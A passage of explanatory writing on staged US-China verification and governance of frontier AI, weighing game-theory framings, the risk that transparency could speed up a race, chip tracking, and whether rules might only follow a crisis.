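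The first two stages are managerial, and the enforcement provisions come only in the fourth. The hope is that governments will accept deeper commitments once they can see what their rivals are doing. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a group of Chinese and Western researchers likewise expect that verification could make more cooperation possible (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The American think tank IFP recommends using the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines on rapid advances in AI.

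This hope is more reasonable if the two countries are in an assurance game than in a prisoners' dilemma. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, think mutual restraint is the rational choice for each of them. If both governments come to agree, seeing the other hold back may be enough for each to do the same.

Transparency could even speed up the race. A government that learns its rival is about to start a very large training run may respond with one of its own, much as players in the laboratory race tended to copy an opponent's unsafe choices. The ozone treaties became stricter over time, helped by new substitutes for the banned chemicals, but frontier AI has no substitute that offers the same power with less risk.

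The stages have no timetable either, and in Gan's model a pause gets harder to sustain as rivals add computing power. The book's website, which hosts the draft, advises against starting with smaller steps because the dangers might not become clearer until it was too late. Barnett also thinks nobody will recognise the point of no return in advance, but he recommends steps that would be useful whatever governments decide later, such as tracking chips, keeping chipmaking in a few countries and exchanging the locations of large data centres. He thinks governments could still reverse a lack of deterrence or a refusal to allow inspections, but would find it almost impossible to undo progress in training methods or the release of a dangerous model.

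Governments may not move through the stages in order. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically possible only after a crisis. If an AI system caused a disaster, leaders might quickly accept limits they had rejected. But to apply those limits, they would still need a list of chips, trained inspectors and working meters, which would take months or years to prepare.
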